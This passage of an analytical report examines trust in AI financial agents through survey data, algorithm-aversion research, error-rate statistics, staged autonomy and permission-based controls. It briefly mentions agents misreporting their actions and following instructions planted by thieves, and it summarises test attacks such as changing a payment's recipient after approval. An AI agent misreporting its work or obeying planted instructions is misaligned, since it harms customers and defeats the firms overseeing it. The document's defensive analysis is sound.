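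The Consumer Reports survey has the most reliable sample, because the research organisation NORC selected households at random instead of relying on volunteers. Even among the same respondents, discomfort varied by task. In that survey, 62% were uncomfortable with an agent buying and selling investments without their approval each time, and 74% were uncomfortable with one applying for credit when it decided they might need it.

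Most of these questions concern an agent that works for the customer. People are even warier of AI that makes decisions about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, fewer than one in ten of whom would let AI make the final decision on a loan without human supervision. Consumer Reports asked a milder question, and 20% said they would be comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgages.

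But 62% were comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes the account if necessary. A freeze can be very inconvenient, and the AI imposes it without asking, so people don't object to every automatic decision. They seem readier to accept decisions that protect their money and that the bank can undo.

### What finance professionals think

Only 15% of chief financial officers (CFOs) were "even considering" AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Fear of Going 'Off Script' Keeps CFOs From Agentic AI*, and most of those were still at an early stage of evaluation. Fewer than 15% can therefore have been ready to deploy agents, but the figure is often cited as the share who were ready. Fosdike (2026) cites it this way, crediting PYMNTS, in *Agentic AI in financial services*, a post for the software vendor SymphonyAI.

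The figure is also imprecise and old. PYMNTS surveyed 60 CFOs in May 2025, so 15% is nine people, and the true share could easily have been from 8% to 26%. By July, in another survey of 60 CFOs, nearly 7% (about four firms) had deployed agents and 5% (three firms) were running pilots, according to PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications*. PYMNTS Intelligence's *How Agentic AI Went From Zero to CFO Test Runs* (2025) reports that most of the CFOs still weren't ready to let agents initiate payments.

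CFOs seem to have a trust gap like the public's. PYMNTS's *Transparency, Not Speed, Could Decide AI’s Future in Finance* found that 98% were comfortable using generative AI to inform strategic planning. Subtracting 15% from 98% would exaggerate the gap, though, because the 15% measures plans rather than comfort, and a CFO might trust agents but have no use for one this year. Cautious CFOs feared payment errors that spread between systems, failures in sanctions checks, and fines.

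Distrust of AI is common among people who fight financial crime, but it isn't the main obstacle. Chartis' *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), a study with the AML software vendor Hawk, surveyed 125 payment and fintech firms. Asked what was stopping them from using more AI, 65% put difficulty interpreting or trusting its output among their top three technical problems, but more named connecting AI to existing systems (78%) and poor training data (72%). Most of these firms still planned to spend more on agents.

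Good surveys of traders' trust in agents are scarce, so the best evidence is what their employers allow. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citadel reportedly don't let AI decide trades by itself. Bridgewater has gone further. Its fund of about $2 billion, launched in July 2024, uses machine learning as the main basis for investment decisions. Firms like these can test AI on private data and would keep the profits if it worked, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why some of them are cautious.

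### When people reject an algorithm

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) ran the best-known experiments on distrust of algorithms, in *Algorithm Aversion*. In several of them, participants forecast how well business students had done, using details from the students' applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make such forecasts. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the accuracy of the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did.

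That choice cost them money, so it was an error of judgement. People seem to forgive human mistakes more easily than similar mistakes by machines.

Other experiments found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) gave people the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The exception was national security professionals, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did and made less accurate forecasts as a result, so experts' distrust isn't always justified.

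These results are compatible. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail and could take as much of its advice as they liked, whereas Dietvorst's had seen theirs make mistakes and had to accept or reject its forecasts outright. A customer is in much the same position as Logg's participants when an agent recommends, and closer to Dietvorst's when it acts alone. Some trust gap would therefore be likely even if the agent were equally accurate in both roles.

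In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) also found that letting people adjust a model's forecasts reduces the aversion. About a third of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, a limit of 2 points worked nearly as well as 10.

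A firm could use this finding well, but it could also use it to make an agent more acceptable to customers without making it much safer. Suppose an app shows a customer tomorrow's trades and lets her change each by up to 10%. She will probably be more willing to use the agent, but if it proposes putting £10,000 into a bad investment, she can only reduce the amount to £9,000.

*Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing*, by Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle, reports the experiment closest to handing over an investment, and it found no aversion to algorithms. Participants chose to tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and not much about who earned them, and after mistakes they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human. However, they couldn't tell skill from luck. This is worrying for trading agents because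 even a very good trader needs about four years to show convincing evidence of skill, so customers who follow recent returns will trust whichever agent has just been lucky.

Few experiments so far have tested how people respond when a language-model agent controls their money. The algorithms in the studies discussed here could fail only by making inaccurate forecasts. An agent can also follow instructions planted by a thief or misreport what it did, so a person may reasonably avoid using one even if they know it forecasts better than they do.

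### What people do with their money

People's stated willingness is a poor guide to their behaviour. In the FCA survey, 13% would be willing to give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, but only about 2% of the sample already gave AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software for everyday money tasks. Some of the others may never have had a suitable offer, but the difference is a reason not to treat the 20% as future customers.

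Surveys of current use disagree too. In EY's survey, 11% said they let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without intervention. In the Consumer Reports survey, only 1% said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without following fixed rules, and most of that 1% described ordinary automation such as overdraft protection. EY covered more countries and distinguished less sharply between AI and fixed-rule automation, so its 11% probably includes many people whose bank makes a scheduled transfer.

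The clearest evidence would come from firms that already offer agents. Mills notes that the US investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents to trade for them. But it is hard to find published figures on how many customers have done so, how much money they risked and how many stopped. Some people will delegate without good evidence, as the users in Barton's study did when they put their own money into trading agents that mostly lost it.

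People also use services they don't trust much. A Gallup poll found that about three in ten US adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise at managing money, compared with eight in ten for financial advisers, according to AP's *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (2026). Yet of those who had sought advice in the past year, about a fifth used AI and only a third used an adviser. Cost explains some of this, since a chatbot may be free. Edward Jones, which sells human financial advice, worked with Gallup on the poll.

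### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is how a customer feels about an agent, while trustworthiness is whether the agent and the firm behind it deserve that trust. Trustworthiness depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how well it resists manipulation, and what the firm does when the agent fails. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that more trust is a poor goal in itself, and that people should trust what is trustworthy and distrust what isn't.

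By that standard, some people trust AI too much. Yonder compared two groups of regular AI users. One group trusted AI to admit when it doesn't know something or to avoid giving misleading information, and the other didn't.

| | Trust AI on this | Don't trust AI on this |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to use autonomous AI for personal finance | 51% | 21% |
| Think they could complain through a formal route if advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong | 39% | 18% |

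There is no such route for advice from a general-purpose tool. The people most eager to delegate are therefore also more likely to think they are protected when they aren't. A firm that measured success by how many customers switched on its agent would do best with this group.

Frequent use of AI doesn't seem to correct such mistakes. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when they judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 49% right, which is no better than guessing. Respondents overall averaged 48%, so many people who distrust AI aren't well informed either.

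### Is the distrust a bias?

There is a reasonable case that the distrust is unjustified. People in Dietvorst's experiments rejected an algorithm that forecast better than the human alternative, and lost money. In both the FCA and Consumer Reports surveys, roughly a quarter of people said that nothing would persuade them to use AI for financial tasks, which suggests that more evidence would not change their minds. Distrust also has a cost. Mills reports that around £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in the UK. If agents earned savers 2 percentage points more on that money, the savers would gain £6 billion a year.

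Refusing an agent can be rational. In the FCA survey, 42% said a main barrier to using AI was that they could manage their finances without outside help. That may well be true for someone with a small current account and one savings account.

Refusal can also make sense for someone who would gain from an agent on average. Suppose an agent earns a customer an extra b pounds a year, but there is a chance p that it causes a loss of L, of which the provider refunds a share r. Delegating is worthwhile on average if

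b > p × L × (1 − r)

If an agent earns a customer an extra £100 a year but could lose her £5,000 with no refund, delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below 2% a year. She has no good way to know whether it is 0.1% or 5%. If the provider promises to refund 90% of the loss, delegating is worthwhile as long as the chance is below 20%. A refund therefore protects a customer who doesn't know how reliable the agent is.

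This is close to what people say they want. The most popular conditions in the FCA survey were clear rules protecting people if something went wrong (32%) and a proven record of accuracy (30%). In the Consumer Reports survey, 47% said they would be more comfortable if they could reach a human at any time to override or stop the agent, and 44% if they knew they would get a full refund for its mistakes. Most agents can't yet offer an independent record of accuracy, and the law on refunds is unsettled.

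Both explanations are probably true of some people, but the evidence suggests that most of the distrust is reasonable for now. In the algorithm-aversion experiments, people rejected a model after researchers had given them a fair comparison with human judgement, which bank customers almost never get. Many customers do seem to trust a useful service once they have experienced it. In the Consumer Reports survey, 70% of the people who had encountered AI in a fraud alert felt positive about it.

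### What would happen if agents improved

Better agents alone won't remove distrust, whether it is mainly a bias or mainly a response to missing evidence and protection. If it is mainly a bias, one widely reported mistake could undo the trust built by years of good performance, and giving customers a little control would raise acceptance more than publishing error rates. If the main problem is missing evidence and protection, customers can't see that the agents have improved. They should become more willing to use them when firms publish independent results and promise refunds, and sooner for tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse.

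A third possibility is that people need time to get used to agents. The FCA survey gives this some support, since 28% of AI users would accept the autonomous version, compared with 20% of all adults. But people who like AI are more likely to use it, so the difference doesn't show that using it made them more willing.

US surveys don't suggest that familiarity alone builds trust in AI. PYMNTS Intelligence, which collected 31,447 responses over 13 months, found that interest in letting AI manage money fell from 20% in September–November 2025 to 16% in July–September 2026. Models improved a great deal over that period. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in 2026, while confidence in AI stayed at about 46%.

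The fall fits both of the other explanations. People may have overreacted to news of agents' mistakes, or they may have noticed that agents were getting more powerful while protections for people stayed the same.

A broker could test whether distrust comes mainly from a lack of protection and evidence or from bias by offering the same agent to four randomly chosen groups of customers. The first group would get the standard offer, the second a full refund for the agent's errors, the third an independent report on its record, and the fourth the ability to make small changes to its trades. If the refund and the report attracted many more customers than the standard offer, most of the distrust would be about protection and evidence. If only the ability to make small changes did, the bias explanation would look much stronger. The broker should also vary how good the reported record is, because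 customers who sign up just as readily after a bad report are not judging the agent's trustworthiness.

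## What competence and oversight would justify delegation?

Customers can seldom judge an agent themselves, so a firm that delegates decisions to one has to do it for them. The firm needs to know whether the agent's decisions cost less than a person's once errors are included, and how much money the agent could lose before somebody stops it.

### A test for delegation

The average cost of a decision is the cost of making it plus the expected cost of getting it wrong. On average, an agent is worth using if

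agent's running cost + agent's error rate × loss per error < person's running cost + person's error rate × loss per error

The loss has to include harm to customers and to victims of crime. If a lender counted only its own losses, wrongly refusing an applicant would appear to cost very little.

Suppose a clerk costs $5 per payment and an agent costs $0.20. Each makes one error in 1,000 payments, and an error costs $2,000. Including errors, the average cost per payment is $7 for the clerk and $2.20 for the agent. The agent would stay cheaper until its error rate reached 0.34%, more than three times the clerk's.

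This comparison treats errors as isolated accidents. But an agent that has started to misread a field on an invoice may misread it on every invoice until someone notices, so the firm has to add another loss:

loss from a repeated mistake = decisions per hour × hours until detection × loss per decision

If an agent makes 600 decisions an hour, a fault that costs $2,000 per decision and takes half an hour to detect loses 600 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $600,000. A clerk who handles 12 payments an hour and repeats the same mistake for half an hour loses $12,000.

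The agent saves $4.80 per payment, or $2,880 an hour, so losing $600,000 in one bad half-hour wipes out the savings from 208 hours of work. If this happens less often than that, the firm still gains on average, but a firm that can't survive a $600,000 loss should instead decide how much it can afford to lose at once and choose controls that keep losses within that limit. To keep the loss to $60,000, it could slow the agent to 60 decisions an hour, detect faults within three minutes, or cap each payment at $200. It could also have the payment software stop payments once the agent has sent $60,000 without a check.

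The stop on the total is the safest of these because it doesn't depend on guessing how quickly people will notice a fault. A fault that affects one decision in ten loses money a tenth as fast, but if people take ten times as long to notice it, the firm still loses $600,000.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

The agent's error rate is usually the hardest number in the test to find. Suppose the true rate is p and the cases are independent. The chance that the agent gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this chance at 5%, we get the highest error rate that a clean run leaves reasonably possible:

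(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works well when n is above 30.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% upper bound) |
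|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The figure for ten cases comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which considers promoting an agent after ten clean approvals. A better rule starts from the failure rate the firm can tolerate for each kind of action. For harmless actions such as reading files, the paper sets this rate at 10%, which requires 29 clean trials. Even a low failure rate can produce failures quickly when an agent works fast. At a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

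A single error in testing makes it considerably harder to show that an agent rarely fails. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests programs that learn by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 tests if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes 30,000 cases with no errors, or about 47,000 with one.

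The firm should therefore fix the number of cases and the definition of a serious error before it starts, or it will be tempted to stop when the results happen to look good. It should also accept that a test may be inconclusive. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent had to pass 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the plausible range for its true pass rate extended down to 78.9%. The paper classifies that result as "inconclusive" rather than as a pass or a fail.

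However, the 95% bound isn't the best guess at the error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a bound in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. After ten cases without a failure, an estimate that initially treats every error rate as equally likely gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next case fails, or 8.3%, about a third of the 25.9% bound. A firm could use the estimate to compare average costs, and the bound to check whether it could withstand an error rate that high.

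An agent may be replaced before a firm has collected enough cases to measure its error rate. A bank with 10,000 alerts a year would need three years to gather 30,000, but the four versions of Claude Opus that Han tested came out within 185 days. Replaying old cases is much quicker, but it works only where the bank knows the right answers. For many decisions, a firm will never be able to show that the version it is using has a very low error rate, so it has to limit the losses from errors.

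### Why a good result stops being valid

The 3/n rule assumes that cases are independent and future cases resemble the tested ones. If a bank tests an agent on 30,000 alerts from 3,000 customers, and the agent either understands a customer's business or doesn't, the evidence is closer to 3,000 independent cases than to 30,000. Running one case 30,000 times would reveal even less about other cases.

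Published safety results are hard to use for a similar reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' claims of zero or nearly zero failures. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result was a count of tasks, each attempted up to 30 times, and Google's was a count of challenges, each made up of 5 to 30 attempts. A buyer can't put these numbers into the same formula, and "0%" reported without the number of cases is even less useful.

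**Changed conditions.** Testing an agent in a calm market shows little about how it will trade in a crash, just as testing it on salaried borrowers shows little about how it will assess freelancers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a list of the conditions it covers, and evidence from those conditions. It recommends testing hardest where failures are likely or severe, because random test cases may rarely include those conditions. For a lending agent, these could include missing pages, two applicants with the same name, or a credit bureau that stops responding halfway through an application.

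A limit on what an agent can pay protects a bank against manipulation better than any measured error rate. Suppose one invoice wording in a million makes the agent pay the wrong person. A random test of 30,000 invoices has about a 3% chance of including that wording, but a criminal who finds it will use it every time. The bank should also hire people to attack the agent, but if they fail, other attackers may still succeed.

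Old evidence about an agent may no longer apply after a change to its model, data or tools. Pan and colleagues want firms to record each change and retest whatever it could affect. Even a repair restarts the count of passed cases, because the agent that passed the first 20,000 isn't quite the one now in use.

A test can also miss whole kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes updating an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure, and ending testing when that limit drops below a chosen threshold. An older estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good illustrates the idea. If 10,000 cases reveal 12 kinds of failure, five of which occurred only once, the chance that the next case reveals a new kind is roughly 5 in 10,000. But this approach also assumes that the next case resembles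 the tested ones.

### Average success and reliability

Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time and still need very different supervision. One might always succeed at four tasks out of five and always fail at the fifth, so a firm can give the fifth to people. The other might fail at each task one time in five, with no warning.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's consistency by running each task several times. If the agent succeeds in a share p of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, because p is 1 or 0. An agent that succeeds in 80% of the runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

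The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models did 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, five times each. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

Overall reliability improved only a little over the 24 months, much less than accuracy did. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Most models performed well when tools broke, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instruction, which matters for a bank because its customers will phrase the same request in hundreds of ways.

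The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than earlier ones. The most common violation in the airline tasks was getting an amount of money wrong. The newest models' stated confidence also came closer to their actual success rate, but on the general tasks it got no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases to send to a person.

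These results cover only two sets of tasks and one agent design for each. Models released since then may be more consistent. The airline test is also far too small to justify approving an agent. Even an agent that succeeded in every run would have done so on only 26 different tasks, so it could still fail about 11% of similar tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents should have to be more reliable as they are given more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks evidence and hands the case to a person. A firm that scores agents this way should also track how many cases they hand over, because an agent that hands over every case would otherwise look perfect.

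### From shadow mode to wider limits

A firm can collect this evidence in stages, giving the agent more authority only when the previous stage has gone well. In shadow mode, the agent decides live cases but its decisions have no effect.

| Stage | Evidence for moving up | Trigger for moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | People who haven't seen the agent's answers find it no worse than staff | None, since it has no effect; a major update sends an agent back here |
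| Recommendation | Staff decide better with its advice than without, and catch planted errors | Staff start accepting planted errors |
| Approval | Nothing happens without approval, and each action matches what the person approved | One action that nobody approved |
| Bounded autonomy | Sampled decisions meet the target, hired attackers can't exceed the limits, and staff have practised stopping the agent | Too many sampled errors, or any breach of a limit |
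| Wider limits | The agent passes new tests at the higher limit | Any of the same triggers, which restore the old limits |

Shadow mode provides the cleanest evidence of how an agent performs on its own. Once people review its work, the record reflects both the agent's performance and theirs. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a clean run may be evidence about the reviewer if the reviewer has been rejecting the bad cases. A bank that gives an agent more autonomy because its last 3,000 approved payments were fine has measured the error rate with a reviewer, but it needs the rate without one. The bank should save each proposal before the reviewer sees it and count the rejected ones as failures.

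Shadow mode also can't show how others will react to an agent's decisions, because those decisions have no effect. A trading agent's simulated orders don't move prices, and criminals have no reason to probe an agent that can't pay them. The firm can learn about these reactions only from live use, so the first live limits should be low.

#### Sorting the cases

Under bounded autonomy, the agent needn't handle every case of a given kind. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a method in which the agent acts on cases whose score passes a threshold and a person handles the rest. The researchers choose the threshold on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on 375 others. They calculate a cautious lower bound for the agent's success on the cases it kept.

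Suppose the agent keeps 300 of the 375 cases and gets 297 right. The lower bound on its success rate is about 97.4%. If reviewers get 95% of the other 75 right, the agent and reviewers together are right at least 0.8 × 97.4% + 0.2 × 95% ≈ 97% of the time. The weak point is the 95%, which the method assumes. A bank should measure it, particularly because the reviewers now receive the hardest cases.

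The boundary can also move with circumstances. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose giving an agent less autonomy in risky, adversarial or customer-facing settings and more for controlled work inside the firm. A bank might let an agent convert currency by itself on an ordinary day but require approval when prices swing sharply. Software should make that switch using a predetermined rule, since the agent may not recognise that the day is unusual.

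#### Moving down

A committee can decide when to give an agent more autonomy, but demotion should be automatic. Suppose a bank tolerates one error in 1,000 and checks 5,000 random decisions a month, so it expects about five errors. If ten errors trigger a demotion, an agent that just meets the standard will be demoted by chance in about 3% of months. An agent with double the tolerated error rate will be demoted 54% of the time, and one with triple the rate 93% of the time. A lower trigger would catch more bad agents but wrongly demote more good ones. The bank has to set the trigger before the first bad month, because managers will have reasons to explain the errors away once they occur.

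Demoting an agent also requires people to take over its decisions. If an agent makes 600 decisions an hour and a person can make 12, the bank needs 50 people to keep up. If the bank has laid those people off, it can only let cases pile up or leave the faulty agent running.

A sudden halt can also cause harm beyond one firm. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of the consortium, a UK group chaired by the Bank of England and the FCA, worried that a kill switch might interrupt payments across the financial system. A bank should therefore be able to return to the previous stage, or to simple rules, without shutting down the whole service.

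### What others have proposed

Han argues that an agent should have only as much authority as the firm can later account for with evidence, however capable the agent is. A firm whose records fall short would have to improve them or narrow what the agent may do alone. Han accepts that keeping good records reduces speed and flexibility, and expects agents' authority to level off below what they are technically able to do, though the experiments didn't test that prediction.

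Keeping a record of an agent's decisions is a good condition for delegating to it, but not a sufficient one. A bank with a perfect record of an agent's bad decisions could find the cause and compensate people, but the record would not prevent the losses.

A different approach separates the agent's reasoning from its power to act. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes a design in which an agent can't send a payment or an order. Instead, it fills in a structured request that states the asset, amount, recipient and the mandate it is acting under. A separate program with fixed rules checks the request against current limits and approvals. If the request passes, the program issues a permission that works once, expires soon, and covers only that exact request. The payment system checks the permission again before it moves money.

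Gong and colleagues compared this with two weaker designs on 36 made-up attacks, such as changing the recipient after approval or using the same permission twice.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Checks beside the agent, before it acts | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Separate program issues single-use permissions | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

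The researchers wrote the attacks and built all three designs, and no language model took part, so the zero mostly confirms that the rules work as written. The middle result is still useful because it shows that checking once, before the action, stopped excessive amounts and missing approvals but not a change of recipient after the check.

The separation works best where someone can write the rule down. For an investment order, the program can check the client's restrictions, the exposure and the trading venue. For a loan, it can check that the agent used an approved model and stayed within its lending limit, and it can send refusals to a person. Like other external limits, these checks don't show whether a permitted decision is good, so the firm would still need evidence that the agent decides well.

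Other proposals use general scales of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the ladder of user roles described earlier, from operator to observer, and suggests certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may run in a given setting. Such scales give firms and regulators a common vocabulary, but the level alone is a limited measure of danger. An agent that sorts invoices under an "observer" is far less dangerous than one that moves pension savings under an "approver". A useful certificate would also have to name the agent's tools, limits and model version.

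Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority included several of these ideas in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It also recommends human approval at checkpoints such as irreversible actions. The framework covers every industry, so a bank still has to work out what error rate is tolerable and how many cases would demonstrate it.

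All these proposals are versions of bounded autonomy. Their aim, as Gong (2026) puts it in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, is for infrastructure to increase the number of actions firms can safely delegate, rather than to give machines as much discretion as possible.

### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face take a harder line in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control the model has over what the program does next. The highest level is an agent that can write and run new code without human constraints. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that at this level the risks outweigh the benefits. They think agents that keep some human control offer a better balance.

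They argue partly from how errors combine. A chatbot's false statement does no damage until someone believes it, whereas an autonomous agent can act on its own false statement, and its next action may build on the result. Greater access also lets an attacker exploit a privacy or security flaw across many systems. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated a large Soviet missile attack and people found the mistake by comparing several warning systems.

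A rising risk doesn't rule out delegating a $200 payment, because people also make mistakes and the benefits may rise faster, as the cost comparison at the start of this section shows. This argument is much weaker for an agent without limits. Running n tests can lower the plausible error rate to 3/n but never to zero, so if nothing caps the loss from an error, no affordable number of tests makes the possible loss acceptable.

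Reviewers miss many errors, so another reply is that human control is often an illusion. The people in 1980 succeeded because they could consult other instruments, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary has nothing to compare it with. The missed errors are therefore a reason to give reviewers independent information, or to replace them with fixed limits, rather than to remove control altogether.

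Competitors or criminals may build fully autonomous agents anyway, but that doesn't make such an agent a safe choice for a bank's own payments.

Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion against fully autonomous agents rules out fewer uses in finance than their title suggests. An agent that can only choose among listed actions, up to a fixed amount, through software it can't change, isn't fully autonomous in their sense. But a bank can drift towards full autonomy by giving such an agent a tool for running code and an employee's login.

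### A trade, a loan refusal and an alert

The three examples below use invented costs. A firm would have to put in its own, and the answers can change when it does.

**A small trade within limits.** An agent keeps clients' portfolios close to their chosen mix by trading up to $2,000 at a time in a large, heavily traded fund. Software rejects any price far from the market's and allows at most 100 trades a day. A person costs $3 per trade and gets 0.5% of them wrong, while the agent costs $0.10 per trade. Reversing a wrong trade costs $40 on average. The agent is therefore cheaper if it gets less than about 7.8% of trades wrong, and roughly 40 trades without an error would support that. If every trade went wrong for a whole day before staff noticed, the loss would be $4,000, or about what the agent saves in 14 trading days.

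This agent passes easily, and a few hundred cases in shadow mode would be plenty. The result doesn't extend to an agent that picks the investments, because a firm may need years to learn whether such an agent has any skill. It also doesn't cover what happens if thousands of other firms' agents trade on the same signal.

An underwriter costs $26 per loan application and an agent costs $1. A refusal that breaks the lender's own policy costs the applicant and the lender a combined $2,500. The $25 saved by using the agent therefore offsets the cost of an error rate about one percentage point higher than the underwriter's. If each is wrong about 10% of the time, senior staff would need to re-examine some 7,000 refusals by each to measure the difference in error rates to within one percentage point.

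Repeated mistakes are a bigger obstacle. With 50 refusals a day, the agent saves about $75,000 over 60 working days. If a flaw affects one refusal in ten and goes unnoticed for that long, 300 people are wrongly refused, which costs $750,000. The lender would have to be confident that such a flaw appears less than once in 600 working days, although its vendor may replace the model several times in that period. The lender would also have to explain each refusal accurately. With these numbers, the agent should only recommend refusals, and a person should make the decision. A lender that kept a fixed model version and audited refusals every week could reasonably conclude otherwise.

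Suppose the agent may close only low-risk alerts, meaning repeat alerts whose circumstances haven't changed. An analyst's review costs $8, the agent's costs $0.30, and a missed case costs $20,000, mostly to victims. Even if analysts made no mistakes, the agent would be cheaper as long as it wrongly closed fewer than about 1 alert in 2,600. To show that it meets this limit, investigators would need to recheck roughly 7,800 of its closures and find them all correct.

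Even this result might not show that the agent can detect crime, because if only one in 5,000 alerts hid a crime, an agent that closed every alert unread would also meet the standard. The bank therefore needs test cases that the agent should catch. Investigators can make these by altering real files, such as by adding a new owner, falsifying sales figures or gradually increasing deposits. If the agent catches all of 60 such cases, it probably misses no more than 5% of similar ones.

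A gang that found a blind spot and used it twice a week would cost $160,000 over four weeks, while the agent would save about $31,000 over the same period if it closed 200 of these alerts a day. Weekly checks with fresh altered cases could cut the loss to $40,000 if they exposed the blind spot at once, and a cap on how far deposits may rise before a person reviews them would reduce it further. With those checks in place, the agent could close these alerts alone. If it misses an altered case or the vendor changes the model, it should need approval again until it passes the tests.
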